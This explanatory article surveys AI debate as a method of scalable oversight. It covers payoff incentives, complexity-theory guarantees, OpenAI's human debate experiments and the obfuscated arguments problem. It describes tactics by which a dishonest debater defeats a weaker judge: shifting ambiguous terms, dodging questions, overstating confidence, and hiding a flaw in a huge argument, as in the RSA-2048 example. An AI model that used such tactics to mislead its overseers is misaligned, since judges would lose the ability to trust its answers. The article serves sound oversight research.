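# Incentives in AI debate: how oversight by debate behaves when the debaters are capable and self-interested

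## How a debate is set up and what the debaters are paid for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines the reward used to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and groups at Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities have since worked on it. The method is appealing because the judge can tell which of two arguments is sound without already knowing the answer, helped by each debater's incentive to expose weak points in the other's argument. Whether that incentive leads debaters to argue for the truth or only to win depends on how they behave once they are skilled at debating.

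### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Developers already train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a person can give. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and then someone has to criticise the criticism. Debate continues this exchange until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the person to settle.

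In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a company that hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This scheme rewards lazy and incorrect answers, even if the physicist is a decent person. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the field's term, scalable oversight, for the general problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

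### The game of 2018

The simplest version has two debaters, by custom Alice and Bob, and runs in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning.

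The judge works from a plain instruction, for instance that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

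A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures, the season and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of argument, chosen by two opponents who each want to win. Similarly, a novice who cannot assess an individual move in Go can still read the final score and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player. This inference depends on the players being strong, though. If Bob does not know about expedited passports, the judge picks Alaska because of an objection that has an easy answer. For this reason, the complexity results in the 2018 paper, which describe how far short debates could reach in principle, assume optimal play.

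The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind language model to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics. Alice, the proposer, gives an answer, and Bob, the critic, attacks it without giving one of his own. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes favour her, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting 0.5 from each would make them add up to zero without changing which option gives each player the highest reward. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but based the debaters' rewards on the votes.

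Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea because the judge has no independent test of honesty. The debaters could therefore earn the joint reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies.

### What the central claim is about

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and kinds of question but not others. Where it holds, they hope both debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

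This claim is about incentives and assumes nothing about the debaters' character. A debater that cares only about winning will lie or tell the truth depending on which wins debates. The 2018 rules let each side choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. But the rules reward being convincing, and Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman system to convince people sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

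Later versions drop some of that freedom. In the DeepMind game, Bob gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if the answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that Bob may lie, because they want correctness and good behaviour from Alice's first turn and mostly do not care how Bob brings that about. The alignment team at UK AISI describes current debate methods as aiming at correctness rather than honesty, and notes that an honest system can still be wrong. "Honest play" in this literature therefore usually means defending the correct answer with true statements, whatever the debater's motive.

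### Training with debate and using debate

"Debate" can refer to a way of training a model, with the judge's verdicts as rewards, or to a way of helping a judge make a decision by having two already trained models argue. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe the first as a training method that makes honesty the best strategy and the second as a mechanism that catches a model when it says something false.

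The 2018 proposal is mainly about training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question, stop after step 2 and take the answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise plan to keep only Alice's first response in deployment. The critique and any rebuttal are there to help score that response accurately during training, when the model tries many answers to many questions. Answers with a flaw that the critic can demonstrate tend to lose, so the model shifts towards answers without one. Any improvement has to show up in the first answer, because no critic will be present later to correct it. Training can therefore succeed with an unpleasant critic, provided the verdicts still favour good answers.

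*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes an arrangement between the two, in which the debate continues after training without human judges and the proposer's output is trusted unless the critic points out a flaw. The critic then has to stay alert to flaws for as long as the system is in use.

Studies of whether debate helps judges usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer before the judge with no opponent. In random consultancy, the AI is assigned either the right answer or a wrong one with equal probability. In open consultancy, it chooses which answer to defend. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents random consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above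 a certain level of capability.

Judges' accuracy is an imperfect guide to incentives, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying adviser with probability 0.6. The truthful adviser's log score is higher by only log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Now suppose two identical debaters argue simultaneously for opposite answers. The judge's probabilities for the two answers must sum to 1, so if the truthful debater gets 0.8, the liar gets 0.2, and the gap grows to about 1.39. In their trial, on 100 grade-school mathematics questions with a single judge model, debate gave truth the largest advantage of the methods they tried. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than a judge working without help. The trial was small and its models are now old, but the scoring method can be applied to any set of rules.

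### Capable and self-interested debaters

Here, a capable debater is one that is better than the judge at the disputed task and can also search for winning moves. A debater can have one ability without the other. Early experiments often imitated the first by giving debaters information that the judge lacked, or as Irving and colleagues put it, by replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". A debater with this extra information may still argue clumsily. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, while training rewarded it for finding whatever persuaded the judge. This kind of search finds weaknesses in the judge as well as flaws in the opponent's argument.

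If Alice is a much stronger debater than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play, in which one model plays both sides, keeps the two roughly equal in strength, although speaking order can still favour one of them.

A self-interested debater chooses whatever raises its own payoff. That payoff usually depends on the verdict, so the way the verdict is converted into a reward affects how the debater plays. Irving and colleagues give an example from Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight because it improves the chance of winning, even though it worsens the expected score. A debater facing a win-or-lose verdict has the same reason to gamble, and may do so by making a misleading statement. If the judge instead awards a score between −1 and 1, a move that worsens the debater's average result also lowers its average payoff. A debater may also want things other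 than a favorable verdict, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds a separate term to the payoff for such aims.

### Honesty as a best move

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the central claim would affect self-interested debaters. Each cell gives Alice's chance of winning, then Bob's. An honest debater beats a dishonest one in eight debates out of ten, and when both are honest or both are dishonest, each is equally likely to win.

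| | Bob honest | Bob dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice honest** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Alice dishonest** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If Bob is honest, Alice wins 50% of her debates when she is honest and 20% when she is dishonest. If Bob is dishonest, she wins 80% when she is honest and 50% when she is dishonest. Honesty is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so the game has one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own), in which both are honest.

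If the honest side's share drops from 0.8 to 0.4, perhaps because the judge falls for confident nonsense, the dishonest side's share rises to 0.6, since the two must add up to one. Against an honest Bob, Alice now wins 0.6 of her debates if she lies and 0.5 if she is honest. Against a dishonest Bob, she wins 0.5 if she lies and 0.4 if she is honest. Dishonesty is now the dominant strategy, so both debaters lie at equilibrium, although their characters have not changed. Each still wins half of its debates, so a developer who looks only at average rewards cannot tell the two games apart.

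An experiment that orders one debater to lie estimates how often an honest debater beats a dishonest one. In the 2018 paper's test, a guessing game with images of handwritten digits, the honest side won up to 88.9 per cent of the time. But a dishonest debater can choose from an enormous range of lies, and the payoff table should record the honest side's result against the best of them. More capable debaters find both better lies and better rebuttals, and much of the disagreement about debate is over which improves faster.

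When there are so many possible strategies, requiring one to be dominant is a strong condition. Rock, paper, scissors has no dominant strategy, but a player who sees the other's move before choosing can always win. Similarly, the Stackelberg condition requires that the second player have a winning reply to each strategy the first player commits to, and the reply may differ for each strategy.

Theorists want the rules of a debate to guarantee completeness, meaning that a debater can successfully defend a true claim, and soundness, meaning that a debater can defeat a false one. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and two co-authors, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false claim with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* below it. On each side, one fixed honest strategy must achieve this against opponents with unlimited computing power.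 *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps this strong form for completeness, with a single proposer strategy that succeeds against every critic. Its soundness guarantee has the Stackelberg form, in which for every proposer there is some critic that limits the proposer's reward for wrong answers, on average over the questions. The paper constructs this critic by repeatedly playing the proposer against itself, which requires the proposer's strategy to be fixed first, so in training the critic has to keep adapting as the proposer changes.

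A good equilibrium is useful only if training can reach it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that no dishonest answer receive a higher reward than an honest one at equilibrium, and that this hold for debaters with realistic limits on computing. Even so, training could circle around the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

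### Four stand-ins for a future debater

Researchers have to predict how more capable debaters will play by studying substitutes for them. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems, describes the best guesses about powerful AI in general as a mix of extrapolation from existing models and calculations of optimal play, with or without limits on computing.

Proofs and economic models assume that each debater finds its best strategy. Their conclusions can therefore apply to debaters stronger than any that exist, as long as the real judge and payoffs resemble the assumed ones.

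Other studies use human debaters. Barnes and her colleagues had experts argue over physics puzzles in front of non-experts, reasoning that if a layperson cannot get good answers from human experts, training a superhuman system by the same rules will probably be hard too. Human debaters improvise and dodge questions in ways theorists would be unlikely to anticipate. They may also be inclined to be honest, so Irving and colleagues recommend assigning sides at random.

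A third group of studies samples arguments from an existing language model, sometimes drawing many and keeping the best. The debaters try to win because the prompt tells them to. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater a statement, makes winning "the primary objective" and forbids conceding, so debaters can't choose a side as they could in the 2018 game. Such results depend on how well the model can play a dishonest debater when told to.

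Trained models need less role-playing, because the reward has shaped how they argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debaters trained on a reading task with consultants trained to persuade without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues did the same with a stronger model and let the proposer choose its own answer. Both experiments show the strategies that debaters learned from a particular amount of training against a particular judge. Longer training or a weaker judge could produce strategies that appeared in neither.

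## What the first proofs guarantee and what they assume

The earliest guarantees for debate come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and worked out which questions it could settle by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. These include many questions that the algorithm could not settle alone. Later proofs reduce how much the debaters must compute and bring back human judgement.

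### What a limited judge can decide

The judge in the 2018 proof runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question ten times as long takes a hundred times as many steps. In an exponential algorithm, the number of steps can double with every added symbol. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself.

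NP is the class of questions for which such an algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of names can check its 44,850 pairs. Whether NP contains anything outside P was still an open problem in December 2026, so "harder" in this field means harder as far as anyone knows.

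A judge who hears one adviser and then checks the advice can settle NP questions. Irving and colleagues compare this setup to training on human approval. In an NP question, a correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. For example, an adviser can prove that a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another by listing them. But if the adviser claims that no such group exists, there may be no short proof to show the judge.

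PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go. A computer could answer it by trying every line of play one at a time and reusing the same memory, although it would never finish in practice.

A two-move game shows how two debaters let the judge answer such questions. Alice claims she has a winning first move. She plays it, Bob replies, and the judge applies the rules to the final position.

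| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays left** | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| **Alice plays right** | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Alice's claim is true, because playing right wins against both replies. She plays right, Bob plays either move, and the judge checks the resulting ending and rules for her. If the bottom-right ending were a win for Bob, her claim would be false, because Bob would have a winning reply to each opening, and the ending the judge checked would favour him. In both games the judge checks one ending out of four. With 20 moves instead of two, there would be more than a million endings, and the judge would still check only one.

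Alice's claim is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means that for the question q, there is a move x such that the judge's check H passes for every reply y. Longer debates add more alternating moves to the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. The proof is two lines long because a textbook theorem turns every PSPACE question into a formula of this kind, which the debaters then play as a game.

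Debate also applies to questions that do not look like games, such as counting. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and her two numbers must add up to 26. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 above it, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after six splits they may be arguing about whether 91 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for ranges far too large for anyone to list.

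The theorem assumes optimal play, since a careless Alice could play left in the table above and lose with a true claim. It also assumes a judging procedure chosen to suit the problem, but human judges' abilities aren't chosen that way. Finally, it assumes that every debate ends with a move the rules can score. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the proposal, considers a dishonest debater who can always find another convincing reply, which would leave a human judge unable to tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

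Some questions will be too deep for any debate of reasonable length. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice may argue that the game will take too long to resolve. She then plays to delay the end, while Bob plays to reach it. If Bob can't end the game within the limit, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward her. This reward must be designed carefully, because debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything.

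Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that, above some level of judging ability, the debaters' abilities, not the judge's, limit what debate can achieve.

### A first test on handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's guessing game used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Two debaters see an image that the judge cannot. One names the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing single non-blank pixels until the judge has seen six, or four in a harder version. The judge, a small neural network trained beforehand on randomly chosen pixels, then picks whichever of the two named digits it scores higher.

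With random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the test images from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 and 85.2 per cent respectively. A search algorithm, rather than trained debaters, picked each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, which comes close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes. The dishonest side could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to work.

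Part of the improvement comes from the rules, because the judge chose between two digits in the debate but among all ten when shown random pixels. In a fairer comparison, the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. Accuracy was then 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Debate still helped, but by much less, so a large share of the original improvement came from making the dishonest debater commit to a digit in advance.

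The successful lies mostly involved a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. The experiment also made lying harder than it would be in conversation, because debaters could mislead only through their choice of pixels and could not misreport them.

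### Proofs for honest debaters with limited computing

The PSPACE theorem sets no limit on the debaters' computing. An honest debater might have to search an entire game tree to find the right move, so a true claim could lose because its defender ran out of time. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with doubly-efficient debate, which is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs close to the amount of computing it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less, even if the dishonest debater uses unlimited computing.

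Their warm-up protocol is similar to the prime-counting debate. Suppose Alice says that a program returns "yes" after a million steps, and Bob disagrees.

1. Alice states what the program's memory contains after 500,000 steps.
2. Bob says which half of the run contains an error.
3. Alice states the contents of memory at the midpoint of that half, and the two repeat the process.
4. After about 20 rounds, a single step remains. The judge carries it out and compares the result with Alice's.

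If Alice's answer is false, at least one of the two halves must contain an error whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can find out which by running the program himself. If her answer is true, she can give correct midpoints throughout, so Bob has no false step to point to. The honest debater needs about as much computation as the program itself. The judge checks only one step but has to read about 20 snapshots of memory, which could be large.

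Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. Alice has to write the whole record before she knows which step Bob will challenge. More generally, the debaters or the judge can question independent copies of a debater that do not see each other's answers, so a copy that improvises a lie risks contradicting another. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check.

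### Adding human judgement

Many useful tasks include steps that no program can check. If a model drafts a contract, somebody has to judge whether each clause means what the client wants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this judgement as an oracle, which answers yes or no in a single step without revealing how it reached the answer. A debater's question to the oracle stands for a model predicting what a person would say, but the judge's questions have to be answered by a real person, so only those count towards the human work required.

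Brown-Cohen and Irving's blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the model using the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan for the review includes an instruction to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires judgement. Alice carries out the whole plan and records her decisions. Bob objects to one of them, and the person judges only that decision, so the protocol needs at most one such judgement however long the review is.

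People do not always give the same answer, so the paper's main theorem models human judgment as a random oracle, which returns yes with some probability. Alice has to state these probabilities. Suppose she claims there is a three-quarters chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, several raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

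If Bob does not object, the review needs a definite yes or no to continue, and Alice must not be free to choose it. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then add the two and keep only the fractional part. This draw is fair as long as at least one of them is honest. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, and no otherwise.

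Errors too small for the raters to detect can still add up. Take a contract of 1,000 clauses that passes only if a reader approves every one. If the chance of approval is 0.999 for each clause, the contract passes about 37 per cent of the time. At 0.998, it passes about 14 per cent of the time. To rule out cases like this, the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small changes in the oracle can move the final result. For a constant K, it requires

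|P(final yes with oracle O) − P(final yes with oracle O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

In the contract example, a difference of 0.001 moves the result by about 0.23, so K would have to exceed 230.

Under this condition, whichever side has the correct answer can win with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this probability. This gives a self-interested debater a reason to play the honest strategy when it has the correct side. The theorem has also been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

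The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², regardless of the task's length. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol as the paper states it has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. Better constants could presumably reduce this number, but the K² growth is harder to avoid because estimating a probability to within 1/K takes roughly K² samples. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the 1,000-clause contract, that square root is about 32.

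### Problems outside the guarantee

The 2023 theorems require the honest debater to go through the whole task in steps that a person could judge, and to predict the person's verdict accurately at each step. If Alice must first find a solution, such as her own plan for the caffeine review, the proof starts once she has it, so the time she spends looking for it does not count.

Some problems have no argument of this kind that is short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a language model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. The model may apply the rule in a few steps, while a justification in steps that people can judge might be as long as the training data. On a common assumption in computer science, the justification is longer than the model's computation by only a polynomial factor, but it can still be too long to write in practice. If the model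 needs 10,000 steps and the justification needs the square of that, Alice has to write 100 million steps.

Debaters could try to save work by expanding only the disputed step of an argument. This fails if both know that the argument contains an error but neither can find it. This is the obfuscated argument problem, which prover-estimator debate was later designed to address.

The random oracle represents raters who disagree with each other, but not raters who share a mistake. The theorems treat the result of the full human-judged computation as correct, so if people consistently overlook one kind of flaw, a perfect debate will reproduce their error. UK AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* calls this a weak point of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

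### How much the judge has to read

The 2023 theorems count questions put to people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the bits that the judge reads from the input and the debate transcript. One debater argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no, and the judge may look at any bit of either text. The debate query complexity of a question is the fewest bits the judge must read, under the best protocol, to guarantee that the honest side wins. This number excludes the length of the transcript and the debaters' computation, which is unlimited.

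Cross-examination keeps down the number of bits the judge reads. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the index of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the index, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits.

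The debaters can do the same with the judge's work. In a PSPACE debate the judge's procedure is a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write out the circuit's computation and Bob can challenge one gate. The judge then reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The paper proves that a judge can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly this way. PSPACE/poly is a version of PSPACE in which the judge also receives a fixed hint for each input length. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge can't do much better, because it must read at least log₂ n of them. Allowing a random procedure with a one-third chance of error lowers that minimum by at most three bits.

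Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a million-bit input, the judge reads about 20 bits, however complex the problem. But 20 bits is only the minimum, because by their own formula a calculation with a trillion gates would take about 43 bits, and one with a million times as many gates would take about 63. Both numbers are still tiny compared with the size of the task.

The bit count is a weaker measure of a person's effort. Nearly all of the bits locate the disputed gate, and only three concern what happened there. Checking a logic gate is trivial, but checking one disputed step in a legal argument could take a lawyer all afternoon. The paper also leaves open whether the logarithmic figure still holds when debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge has to consult people.

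### Why the judge needs a second debater

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any PSPACE question. The method turns the question into polynomials and tests the prover's claims about them at random points, which is very likely to expose a false claim. The judge needs the whole calculation as an explicit formula, and nobody has such a formula for human judgement. A person can say whether a given clause is fair, but the method would also need the person's verdict at points that don't correspond to any clause.

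A proof relativises if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, since there are black boxes for which a single prover cannot reach all of PSPACE. The debate theorem does, and its proof uses competition between debaters where Shamir's uses polynomials. The judge may need to consult the black box to score the final position, but the rest of the proof stays the same.

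A protocol must relativise, but one that does can still fail for the reasons above. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of them truthful. The truthfulness requirement slightly overstates what the 2023 theorems assume. They prove that an honest strategy exists and wins, but training would still have to make a debater adopt it.

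Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough in two cases, even with a black box. In the first, the task is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers never changes the result, so the judge can spot-check them. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. In the second, the black box has a simple algebraic form, which a database can have if it is suitably encoded.

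A critic is still useful in a case like the 1,000-clause contract. Suppose every reader would agree that one clause is unacceptable and the rest are fine. A judge who checks 100 clauses at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Asking three people about each sampled clause would guard against a careless reader, but it wouldn't make the sample more likely to include the bad clause. A critic who has read the contract can point to it.

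### The assumptions behind each theorem

All the debate theorems assume that a debater cares only about the verdict and plays its winning strategy whenever it has one. They also allow the dishonest side unlimited computing power, but they differ in their other assumptions.

| Theorem | Honest debater | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE debate (2018) | Has unlimited computing and plays perfectly | Follows a polynomial-time procedure that suits the question, and scores the final position without error |
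| Halving protocol (2023) | Can run the whole computation and predict every human answer it uses | Reads about log₂ T memory snapshots for a task of T steps, checks one step correctly, and always answers a question the same way |
| Cross-examination (2023) | Can write out or recheck every step in a form people can judge | Rules correctly on the disputed step, and always answers a question the same way |
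| Random oracle (2023) | Can estimate the probability of each human answer closely | Gives independent answers with fixed probabilities, on a task that meets the Lipschitz condition with a small K |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Has unlimited computing and knows the judge's procedure | Follows a fixed procedure and reads the chosen bits without error |

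## Experiments with people as debaters and judges

In 2019 no language model argued well enough to show how debate would work in ordinary language, outside the proofs, so researchers at OpenAI used people who understood the subject as debaters. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer with any argument the rules allowed. If the dishonest debater kept winning, the rules had a weakness.

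### Looking for ways to cheat

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The best questions were ones that the debaters understood thoroughly but attentive laypeople often got wrong. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed the right answer but none of the debaters could explain it.

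The team ran debates, identified the tactic behind each failure, changed the rules to prevent it and tried again. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical gain over a baseline.

At first the debaters exchanged free text, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but even clever, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question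 to gain control of the discussion.

The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater makes a few short claims and objects to the other's, and the next round deals with only one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both sides write at the same time and must present their own case, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the whole debate attacking their opponent's framing of the problem.

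Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem, because the debaters had only 250 characters to explain unfamiliar concepts. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If the phrase refers only to the ice, the displacement does increase, but no water has to spill. If it refers to the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater can use whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack.

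The countermeasure to this tactic was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it consistently gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows them to the judge.

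Researchers can copy a model but not a person, so they devised substitutes for copying a debater. In one, a debater whose opponent gives an unexpected answer can return to the point where the term first appeared and continue the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, each debater has a teammate who reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the question.

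In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed further problems and the rule changes they made in response.

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| A debater makes true claims that together give a false impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer, instead of disputing one of them |
| Debaters argue over whether a loosely worded statement counts as true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
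| A debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| A debater overstates its certainty | Debaters give probabilities, and a scoring rule rewards accurate ones |

The last row concerns how verdicts become rewards. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the dishonest one says 99.99. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A logarithmic score gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18, because the dishonest debater scores so low when the claim is false. Training debaters to maximise this score rather than their number of wins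 therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

The 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a very large argument with a small flaw. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false, and therefore that some step was wrong, without knowing which one.

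Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because its factors are so hard to find. Fast tests show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater still claims that it is prime. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the debater splits this claim into two parts, but the difficulty is easier to see with 1,000 parts.

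1. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all 1,000 claims were true, the number would be prime.
2. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, and the smaller one lies in exactly one of the ranges. So 999 of the claims are true and one is false.
3. The dishonest debater chooses the ranges so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. The honest debater can say only that each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false.
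4. The debate moves to one range, which the dishonest debater splits into 1,000 smaller ones. When the debate then moves to one of these, the chance that it has followed the false claim both times is one in a million.
5. After enough rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can check. It is almost certainly not a factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

The honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to do better. Neither debater knows where the flaw is, but the dishonest debater does not need to know.

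The same trick works in formal logic for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each claim again using a new statement that is 50 per cent likely to be true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and nobody can tell which without working out whether the statements the debater picked are true.

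In a physics debate, the statements also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater chooses a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

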